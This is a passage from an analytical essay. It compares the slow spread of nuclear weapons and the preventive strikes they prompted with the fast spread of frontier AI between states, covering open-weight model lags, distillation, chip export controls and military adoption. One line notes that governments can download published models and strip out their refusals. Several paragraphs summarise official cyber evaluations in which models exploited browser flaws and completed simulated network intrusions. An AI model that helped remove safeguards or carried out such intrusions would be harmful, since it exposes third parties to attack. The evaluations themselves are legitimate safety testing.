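| Pakistan | 1998 | 24 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 8 |

On average, another state joined the list every seven or eight years. The gap before Pakistan is long partly because the list is based on tests, and Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb by the late 1980s. South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory during the 1990s.

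### Why the bomb spread slowly

Physicists in several countries understood the principle of an atomic bomb before anyone built one. The harder task was to obtain *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and weapons normally use uranium in which that share is about 90%. Raising the share that far takes a large enrichment plant. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the used fuel. A government that steals a bomb design still has to build and run such plants.

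Civilian nuclear power makes it easier to build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that states receiving civilian nuclear help have been more likely to seek and acquire the bomb, especially if they later face an international crisis. But according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022), a civilian programme also makes a parallel weapons programme easier for outsiders to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. A civilian programme may therefore make a state more able to build a bomb but less willing to try.

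Germany and Japan have had the industry to build a bomb for decades, so scarce material cannot explain why they never did. The United States had promised to defend both. It could also threaten to withdraw such a promise, as it did in the 1970s to make South Korea abandon a weapons programme. Britain and France built their own weapons despite American guarantees. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

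The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognised five nuclear states. All other members promised not to acquire the bomb and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In 1946 the United States had proposed an earlier system of control, the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the later treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. On this view, bipolarity helped make the treaty possible, because two states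 could agree on it and then press their allies to sign.

### Strikes that governments considered

Slow diffusion did not remove the motive for preventive war. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about stockpiling atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) cites historians who found that senior American officials seriously considered attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

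The usual explanation for their restraint is that a war would have been too hard to fight. The United States had demobilised most of its army, had few bombs, and knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to limit an attack to it. Other historians reply that the country rearmed within two years after 1950 and could have done so earlier. They emphasise moral objections to an unprovoked attack that would have killed millions of civilians.

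In the early 1960s President Kennedy considered using force against China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann lists tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs among the options. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

Five years later the two superpowers' roles were reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. The Nixon administration, which had begun to see China as a possible counterweight to Moscow, did not encourage the idea.

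Looking for a partner was common. Most of the cases below come from Fuhrmann's survey.

| Period | Would-be attacker and target | State it approached or hoped to involve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | United States, China | Soviet Union | No strike |
| 1967 | Egypt, Israel | Possibly the Soviet Union | No strike |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | United States | No strike |
| 1970s | Soviet Union, South Africa | United States | No strike |
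| 1977 | Israel, Iraq | Iran | Iran declined; Israel struck alone in 1981 |
| 1981 | Libya, Israel | Iraq and the Soviet Union | No strike |
| 1982–87 | India, Pakistan | Israel | No strike |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria | United States | The United States declined; Israel struck alone |
| 2025 | Israel, Iran | United States | Both struck |

No joint attack took place in the first eight cases. This fits the argument that a third power will often protect a threatened state, if only by refusing to help its enemy. The cases are weaker evidence that the refusals prevented strikes, because American officials also thought the military consequences of attacking China would be too serious, and Israel twice went ahead alone.

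### When states strike

States attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007, mostly during wars. The wartime attacks included the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iraq's bombing of an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. That count leaves out American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which came between full-scale wars but during a continuing conflict over inspections.

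Attacks that governments considered but did not make are harder to count, because the evidence is often secret. Fuhrmann's survey describes ten pairs of states in which one wanted or considered a strike but never made it. This count excludes Iran, whose case was still open when he wrote. In some of these pairs, such as the Soviet Union and China in 1969, the target already had nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested explanations for why states attack other states' nuclear programs, using the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state did so or seriously considered it. They found this was more likely when the two states had been in a violent conflict before, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international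 condemnation seemed to make little difference.

Individual cases suggest that those costs matter. Indian officials feared international condemnation if they bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant, and George W. Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected a severe political reaction. Fuhrmann and Kreps may not have found this effect because they grouped attacks with attacks that governments only considered. A government that backs out at the last moment for fear of the consequences still counts as having considered a strike. Costs could therefore strongly affect whether governments carry out an attack even if they have little effect on whether governments plan one.

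The finding about autocracies also needs careful interpretation. Every non-nuclear state that suffered a strike had a non-democratic government, but several democracies that sought the bomb, such as Britain and France, were allies of the United States, and those able to attack them had little reason to do so.

### Osirak and Iran

In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the centrepiece of its nuclear programme, in a raid that killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor, and international inspectors monitored it. After the raid, France refused to give Iraq any more nuclear help, which delayed the programme further.

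Scholars still dispute how much the raid achieved. In 1991 American aircraft missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. Iraq might have built secret sites even without the raid, so their discovery does not prove that the raid made matters worse.

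In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought openly, Iran's facilities were spread across many sites, and its engineers could rebuild them. The first reason no longer held after 2024, when the two states attacked each other directly with missiles and aircraft. By May 2025 Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. Israel began bombing nuclear and military targets on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

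Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at targets across the Gulf and obstructed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a form of retaliation that Fuhrmann had discussed years earlier. The second war fits the expectation that an attack which only delays a rival leaves the attacker with the same problem later. However, it also had aims beyond the nuclear programme, so it does not by itself show that the first strikes failed.

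### What happens as a programme nears success

In the basic bargaining model, everyone knows when power will shift. Bas and Coe made the timing uncertain. In their model, one state has a new weapon, and its rival has some chance of acquiring it in each period. The first state can attack now or wait.

Suppose the two states share a prize worth 1 per period and value the next period at 0.9 of the present one. The leader's chance of winning a war is 0.70 while it alone has the weapon and 0.50 once the rival has it too. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 in that period and every later one. If λ is the chance that the rival gets the weapon before the next period, the leader compares the following amounts.

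1. War now is worth (0.70 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.9) = 6.5 to the leader.
2. If the rival gets the weapon, it can demand 0.45 per period, which is what it could expect from fighting. The leader keeps 0.55, worth 5.5 in total.
3. If the leader waits one period, it can receive at most the whole prize in the meantime. It can then still attack if the rival has not succeeded. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9[5.5λ + 6.5(1 − λ)] = 6.85 − 0.9λ.
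4. The leader attacks if 6.5 is larger than this amount, which requires λ to be above about 39%.

If the weapon raised the leader's chance of winning to 0.90 instead of 0.70, the leader would attack once λ passed about 6%. The leader would never attack if losing its monopoly cut its chance of winning by no more than 0.10, the combined cost of war per period.

A programme's chance of success usually rises as it advances, so the pressure to attack it rises too. Suppose the leader in the first example puts λ at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years. It waits for three years and attacks in the fourth, but there is a 32% chance (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) that the rival gets the weapon before then. The rival has a reason to hide its progress as well as the programme itself, because a leader that cannot tell how close the rival is to a weapon may wait too long.

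Bas and Coe think this may have happened in the 1940s. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested one in August 1949. American leaders may have delayed spending on war preparations because they thought they had several more years. Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show whether this or the cost of war explains American restraint.

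The Chinese case favours the explanation based on cost. In late September 1964 the American secretary of state announced that China might test a bomb soon. The United States had the warning it had lacked in 1949 but still did not attack.

The model also leaves out strikes that only delay a programme, which work best early. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked, and neither was about to build a bomb. If a government waits for clearer evidence of danger, its rival may spread the work across many sites, as Iran did, making a limited strike less likely to remove the threat.

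In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a situation in which the rival decides whether to invest in a nuclear programme and the leader has only imperfect information about its progress. This can lead to surprise tests, crises over suspected progress and mistaken preventive wars.

### War before anyone has the weapon, and war when it spreads fast

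The period when only one state has nuclear weapons is not necessarily the most dangerous. Bas and Coe show that war can break out before either side has them, if both understand the weapons' effects and one is much more likely to get them first. They illustrate this with the Six-Day War of 1967. Some historians argue that Israel feared an Egyptian attack on its nuclear facility at Dimona and took Egyptian troop movements as preparation for one. Other historians reject this account, so the war is a useful illustration of their model but not a strong test of it.

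Bas and Coe also describe an earlier case in which a weapon spread quickly among many groups. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes in northern New Zealand began buying muskets from European ships. They attacked tribes without muskets, and the wars that followed lasted almost 30 years. Some estimates put the loss at more than a quarter of the Maori population. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes fought because they expected other tribes to get muskets soon. But muskets also made raiding easier, and potatoes, which Europeans had introduced, gave war parties food for longer journeys. The northern tribes might have attacked for conquest even if they had expected to keep their advantage.

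### Waltz and Sagan on more nuclear states

Waltz thought two great powers were safer than several, but he was much less worried about the number of nuclear powers. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that the bomb makes the damage a major war would do so obvious that leaders avoid one even when they misjudge each other. A state need not match its rival's arsenal, because a few bombs that survive an attack can destroy several cities. His evidence was that nuclear states had been careful with each other despite bitter disputes. The fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969, for example, never became a general war.

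Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that the organisations that control nuclear weapons follow routines, protect their own interests and make mistakes. He questioned whether new nuclear states would meet three requirements of deterrence: no preventive war while a rival is still building its force, weapons that can survive an attack, and no accidental or unauthorised use.

Waltz found it hard to imagine preventive strikes against states that might already have nuclear weapons. Sagan pointed to senior American officers who favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, before President Eisenhower ruled it out. Sagan thought a government with weaker civilian control of the military might have followed their advice.

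Waltz expected any state to be able to protect a few weapons from attack by hiding or moving them. Sagan noted that the American air force kept its bombers on vulnerable bases in the 1950s until civilian analysts pressed it to change. To illustrate the risk of accidents, he described a scheduled American missile test during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that Soviet observers might have mistaken for an attack. Waltz answered that none of these failures had led to a nuclear explosion or a war.

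The record is compatible with both views. If the risk of nuclear use were 1% a year, the chance of no use in the 81 years since Nagasaki would be 44%. At 3% a year, it would be about 8%. The record is therefore evidence against a high yearly risk, but not against a lower one that would still be unacceptable over a century.

Both sides have drawn new evidence from India and Pakistan. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the dividing line in Kashmir near Kargil, and the two states fought for about two months. Waltz's supporters point out that India did not send its troops across the line and that the war stayed small. Sagan saw Pakistan's military leading an operation and taking an extraordinary risk under the protection of nuclear weapons.

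The speed of diffusion matters to this dispute because Waltz favoured a gradual spread, which would give new nuclear states time to learn caution and others time to adjust. His argument does not cover a powerful weapon that reaches many states at once. Sagan's worries would be greater in that case, since many organisations would be inexperienced at the same time.

Fear of a new nuclear state may also be exaggerated. Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded a change in another state's behaviour. Nuclear states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. If the bomb does little to help a state extract concessions, its rivals have less reason to fear its future demands, and so less reason to attack before it acquires one, though they may still fear that it would use the bomb.

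### Two poles or the bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Bipolarity and nuclear weapons are both possible causes. The rivalry had two poles from 1945 and two nuclear arsenals from 1949, so both causes were present for all but the first four years. If either alone would have given a 90% chance of peace, we could not tell from the peace which was responsible.

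The length of the peace does not settle the question either. Between 1815 and 1914, Europe had several great powers and no nuclear weapons, yet it had two periods without a major war that each lasted nearly as long.

Events since the Cold War slightly favour the view that nuclear weapons, rather than bipolarity, kept the peace. Bipolarity ended in 1991, and the major nuclear powers have still not fought a full-scale war with each other. Nuclear-armed states other than the two leading powers have fought seriously, as the Soviet Union and China did and as India and Pakistan did, but neither conflict became a general war. However, American predominance after 1991 could explain part of the peace since then.

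Some scholars doubt both explanations. John Mueller thinks the effects of nuclear diffusion have been almost imperceptible. Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, argued that leaders feared the consequences of anarchy and deliberately changed how their states dealt with each other. He pointed to the lasting peace among industrial democracies as evidence that states can escape the cycle in which each one's search for security threatens the others. His argument explains peace within the Western alliance better than it explains why the Soviet Union and the United States avoided war in 1962, long before their relations changed.

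Bipolarity may also have helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, because two dominant states could protect their allies and press them to forgo the bomb. This is consistent with Milner and Solstad's finding that many technologies spread more slowly when power is concentrated. The Cold War therefore cannot show what effect nuclear weapons would have had among six rival great powers, or what effect bipolarity would have had if the bomb had spread in months.

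### Where the comparison with AI holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Common reasons for the comparison are that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to national power and could cause harm on a very large scale. Some of the works also compare the advanced chips used to train AI models to fissile material. Chips are physical, and a few companies control the main steps in making them, so governments can try to restrict who gets them.

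Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out limits to this comparison. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. A trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, have no nuclear equivalent.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Trained model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Physical | Physical | A computer file |
| How another state obtains more | Produces or buys it | Manufactures or buys them | Copies the file |
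| Detection | Radiation can help | No radiation | A copy can leave no visible trace |
| After the owner shares it | The owner has less | The owner has fewer | The owner still has all of it |

A state that acquires a model's weights still needs chips to run it, so chip controls still have some effect. But running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it. Publishing the weights therefore lets other states skip the most expensive step, much as if a nuclear power could give away enriched uranium without reducing its own supply.

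Another difference is that governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and improve it faster than international institutions usually respond. The bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima, but experts and governments still disagree about the risks of AI, which makes it harder to agree on what to restrict.

Secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union even when a government controlled the whole project. Toby Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas in AI would leak under similar security and that rival teams would stay close behind. A country that obtained the key ideas behind the bomb still needed years of industrial work to build one. How much work remains after an AI leak depends on what leaks, since a rival with only a research idea must still train a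 model, while a rival with stolen weights already has a trained one.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails, because comparing AI with uranium may show how a policy for AI would need to differ from one that worked for uranium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed to give up one type of weapon in return for civilian nuclear power. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model can serve a hospital, a software company and an army, so a state that agreed to do without advanced AI would lose much of the civilian benefit along with the military one.

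## How fast frontier AI spreads, and which states can use it

In 2026 Chinese companies were releasing AI models about as capable as the best American models from four to eight months earlier, whereas the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States did. Anyone could download most of these Chinese models. But a state that downloads a model may lack the chips to run it widely or the organisation to put it to use, so fast copying does not necessarily make many states powerful.

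### How far behind the copies are

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A *closed* model stays on its developer's servers, and customers pay to use it. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the gap between open and closed models also roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

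From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which that model would have matched the best model of any kind. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as a match if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must simply have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

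Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on this index. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scores 153.5. By the stricter test, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew daily until a better open model appeared. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a low estimate of the open models' lag. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

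*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only the ability to break into computer systems. It compares two open Chinese models with closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained novice could solve to ones that usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, and one of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

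AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the gap between them determines the model's chance of solving the task. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GPT-5.5 led by 460 points on CAISI's combined scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 had about a 93% chance.

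Later measurements suggest a lag of around six months. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 in July and rated it level with models from December 2025 overall and from February 2026 on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October result in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed closed frontier models by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

| Evaluator | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Lag |
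|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | about 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability; cyber | 6 months; 4 months |
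| Epoch AI | Best available, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Some analysts see a much smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model trailed by 3% in early October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one public benchmark. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and scores bunch together near the top of a scale. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that Chinese models may score lower than they should when testers run them through outside hosting companies. A gap of six months seems the best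 single estimate for late 2026, with a range of about four to eight months depending on the task.

### How the capability travels

Frontier AI spreads fastest when developers publish model weights. A ministry or an army can download a published model within hours, strip out its refusals and run it on its own machines, where the developer can't monitor it or take it back. A government that only wants to use AI therefore doesn't have to reproduce the technology, as long as some company keeps publishing. But companies can delay or stop publication. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. If Chinese developers stopped publishing altogether, most other countries would fall further behind the United States, but China would not.

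Researchers also publish methods. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Even when a company publishes nothing, its rivals learn from a successful product that the approach works, and can stop spending money on alternatives.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends another company's stronger model a very large number of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. By paying for the answers, it gets some of what the other company achieved through expensive trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that distillation is widely believed to explain much of China's progress, though several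 leading Chinese developers dispute this. American companies have responded by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone, and by trying to detect customers who collect answers in bulk.

A developer that relies on distillation cannot easily overtake the model it learns from, and it misses whatever that model refuses to show. This might explain a weakness of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but a company distilling from the public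 versions would have run into them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also raises distillation as a possible reason. But Moonshot may instead have had less computing power or put less effort into these skills.

Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation over time. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train V4 Pro and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If the two models are about equally good, as CAISI found, DeepSeek needed roughly a seventh of the computation eight months later. Using a model gets cheaper too. AISI found that on cyber tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. V4 Pro has a smaller price advantage over cheap American models. It cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini,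 depending on the test. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

Theft and hiring can spread what companies keep to themselves. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese firms. People who change jobs also take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and why. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese researchers increasingly stay in China, which weakens an old American advantage.

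### Chips, power, money and export controls

A copied model still needs a data centre to run, and the chips are much harder to copy than the model. Tom's Hardware lists the peak speed of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip as 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) in low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin reaches between 35 and 50 petaflops, depending on the workload. A Chinese company would need roughly 17 to 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin's peak speed, and more in practice, because chips lose time exchanging data when many work together.

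More chips also need more electricity. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. China can probably meet this demand, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Electricity is a greater obstacle for middle powers such as Japan or Britain, where it is expensive and grid connections can take years.

Lack of money limits Chinese AI more than lack of electricity does. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Publishing models for free makes them popular but brings in little revenue. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea thinks Chinese AI companies could stay unprofitable until 2030.

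The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, which is less advanced than its best chips, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), by late 2026 exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any country if the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

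The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption from this requirement for American-based companies that report every month.

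The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the limit to the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at a precision common in training, and a well-run project might use 40% of that. At this rate, 750 chips would take about a year to train a model like V4 Pro and about seven years to train GPT-5. Lower precision could halve these times. The limit would therefore hinder training a frontier model but allow a company to run an existing one for many users. The rule counts linked data centres together but not unconnected ones, so a company could also rent smaller amounts of computing power in several places, which would suit everyday use better than a single large training run.

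It is too early to judge the controls' effect. In late November Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asia. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months if distillation also becomes harder, but it doesn't explain how it got that figure. Controls may also strengthen Huawei's chips as an alternative. DeepSeek is moving its software to them, which would matter little in 2027 but could matter a great deal if they improve.

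### From having a model to gaining power from it

Long before today's AI models, political scientists studied why some states benefit from an available technology and others don't. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that adopting a military innovation takes money and what he called organisational capital, the ability of an armed force to change how it works. Adoption takes less money when the technology also has civilian uses. He expected more organisational capital in forces that spend on experiments, define their main task broadly and are young enough not to have fixed habits.

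Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and after a century only a few navies can operate fleets built around them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing but requires a group to reorganise itself, and Horowitz found that younger terrorist groups adopted it more readily than older ones. States that cannot adopt an innovation may look for allies that have adopted it, or for a cheap way to counter it.

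Horowitz's theory implies that few states will train frontier models, because training is so expensive, but that most can afford to run open-weight models, which is cheap and has obvious civilian value. These states will differ in how well their armies adapt planning, troop training and command to AI, and a large, proud army may do this worse than a small one that has just fought a war. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz added that leads should be short where civilian companies drive the technology and longer where militaries need something with no civilian market.

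In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that weapons have become so complex that espionage and reverse engineering no longer allow a state to catch up cheaply. Germany needed two years to launch a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, largely with skills that its shipyards and steelworks already had. China had access to stolen American designs and a growing industry, but it fielded its counterpart to the F-22 stealth fighter only in 2017, twelve years after the American aircraft entered service, and for some years flew it with Russian engines. Much of the necessary knowledge was held by engineers and firms that had learned it by building earlier aircraft.

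AI weights seem to be an exception to Gilli and Gilli's argument, because whoever copies them gets the finished product without having to understand how it was built. But the argument fits the rest of the system well. The most advanced chips need machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make, and China has tried for years to replace them. A fighter, missile or air-defence network that uses AI also needs sensors, secure communications and test data that no one publishes. The argument therefore predicts that models will spread much faster than the weapons built around them.

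Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that states rise more by spreading a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, through many industries than by inventing it or dominating the newest sector. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity over several decades because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its industries. For AI, Ding would give more weight to how many companies, hospitals and ministries can use a model well than to who has the best one. He has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than its research output suggests. If he is right, a six-month lag in models would be a poor predictor of the balance of power in 2040.

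These three theories all treat skilled people as the bottleneck. AI could ease it by doing some of the skilled work itself, and this has gone furthest in cyber attacks. According to an October 2026 report on Epoch's list, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's network attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders. A state with few trained hackers can therefore buy at least part of their ability as computing time. An army cannot buy a reorganised logistics corps this way, so adoption capacity probably still determines most of what AI adds to military strength, but less of it in cyberspace.

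### Smaller wars as a channel

Armies also learn to use AI by fighting, and others learn from them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. The paper examines how civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states could add to the risk of catastrophe as AI advances. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most since records began in 1946.

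Fighters learn in war how to use a weapon under fire, get past countermeasures and fit it into existing tactics, and they cannot get this experience by downloading a model. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports later claimed that men linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly drones. The increase began before those reports, so the reported training cannot have caused it, and Kempkey and colleagues note that so far human skill has spread, rather than knowledge of AI. This agrees with Horowitz's argument that practice and organisation are harder to acquire than equipment.

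They think more small wars would probably make a great-power war more likely. One of their models estimates the rate of great-power wars by multiplying the rate of small wars, the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share of such crises that leaders fail to defuse. With invented numbers of 60 small wars a year, 10% for each of the first two shares and 5% for the last, the result is 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.03 great-power wars a year, or about one every 33 years. If faster weapons leave leaders less time and the failure rate rises to 10%, the risk doubles even with the same number of small wars.

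They are less sure about the spread of battlefield AI. They expect small wars to speed up military competition by showing what AI can do, but whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. If armies mainly learn from small wars how to stop an advance with cheap drones, each great power may think an attack on another would fail. They estimate the direction of each effect, not its size, and assume in every case that smaller states and armed groups obtain capable AI.

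### How many AI poles there are

By most measures there are two AI powers, and they are far from equal.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Europe 3 |
| Share of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | Britain $4.5 billion |
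| Score of best model on a general index, November 2026 | 65 | 47 | |

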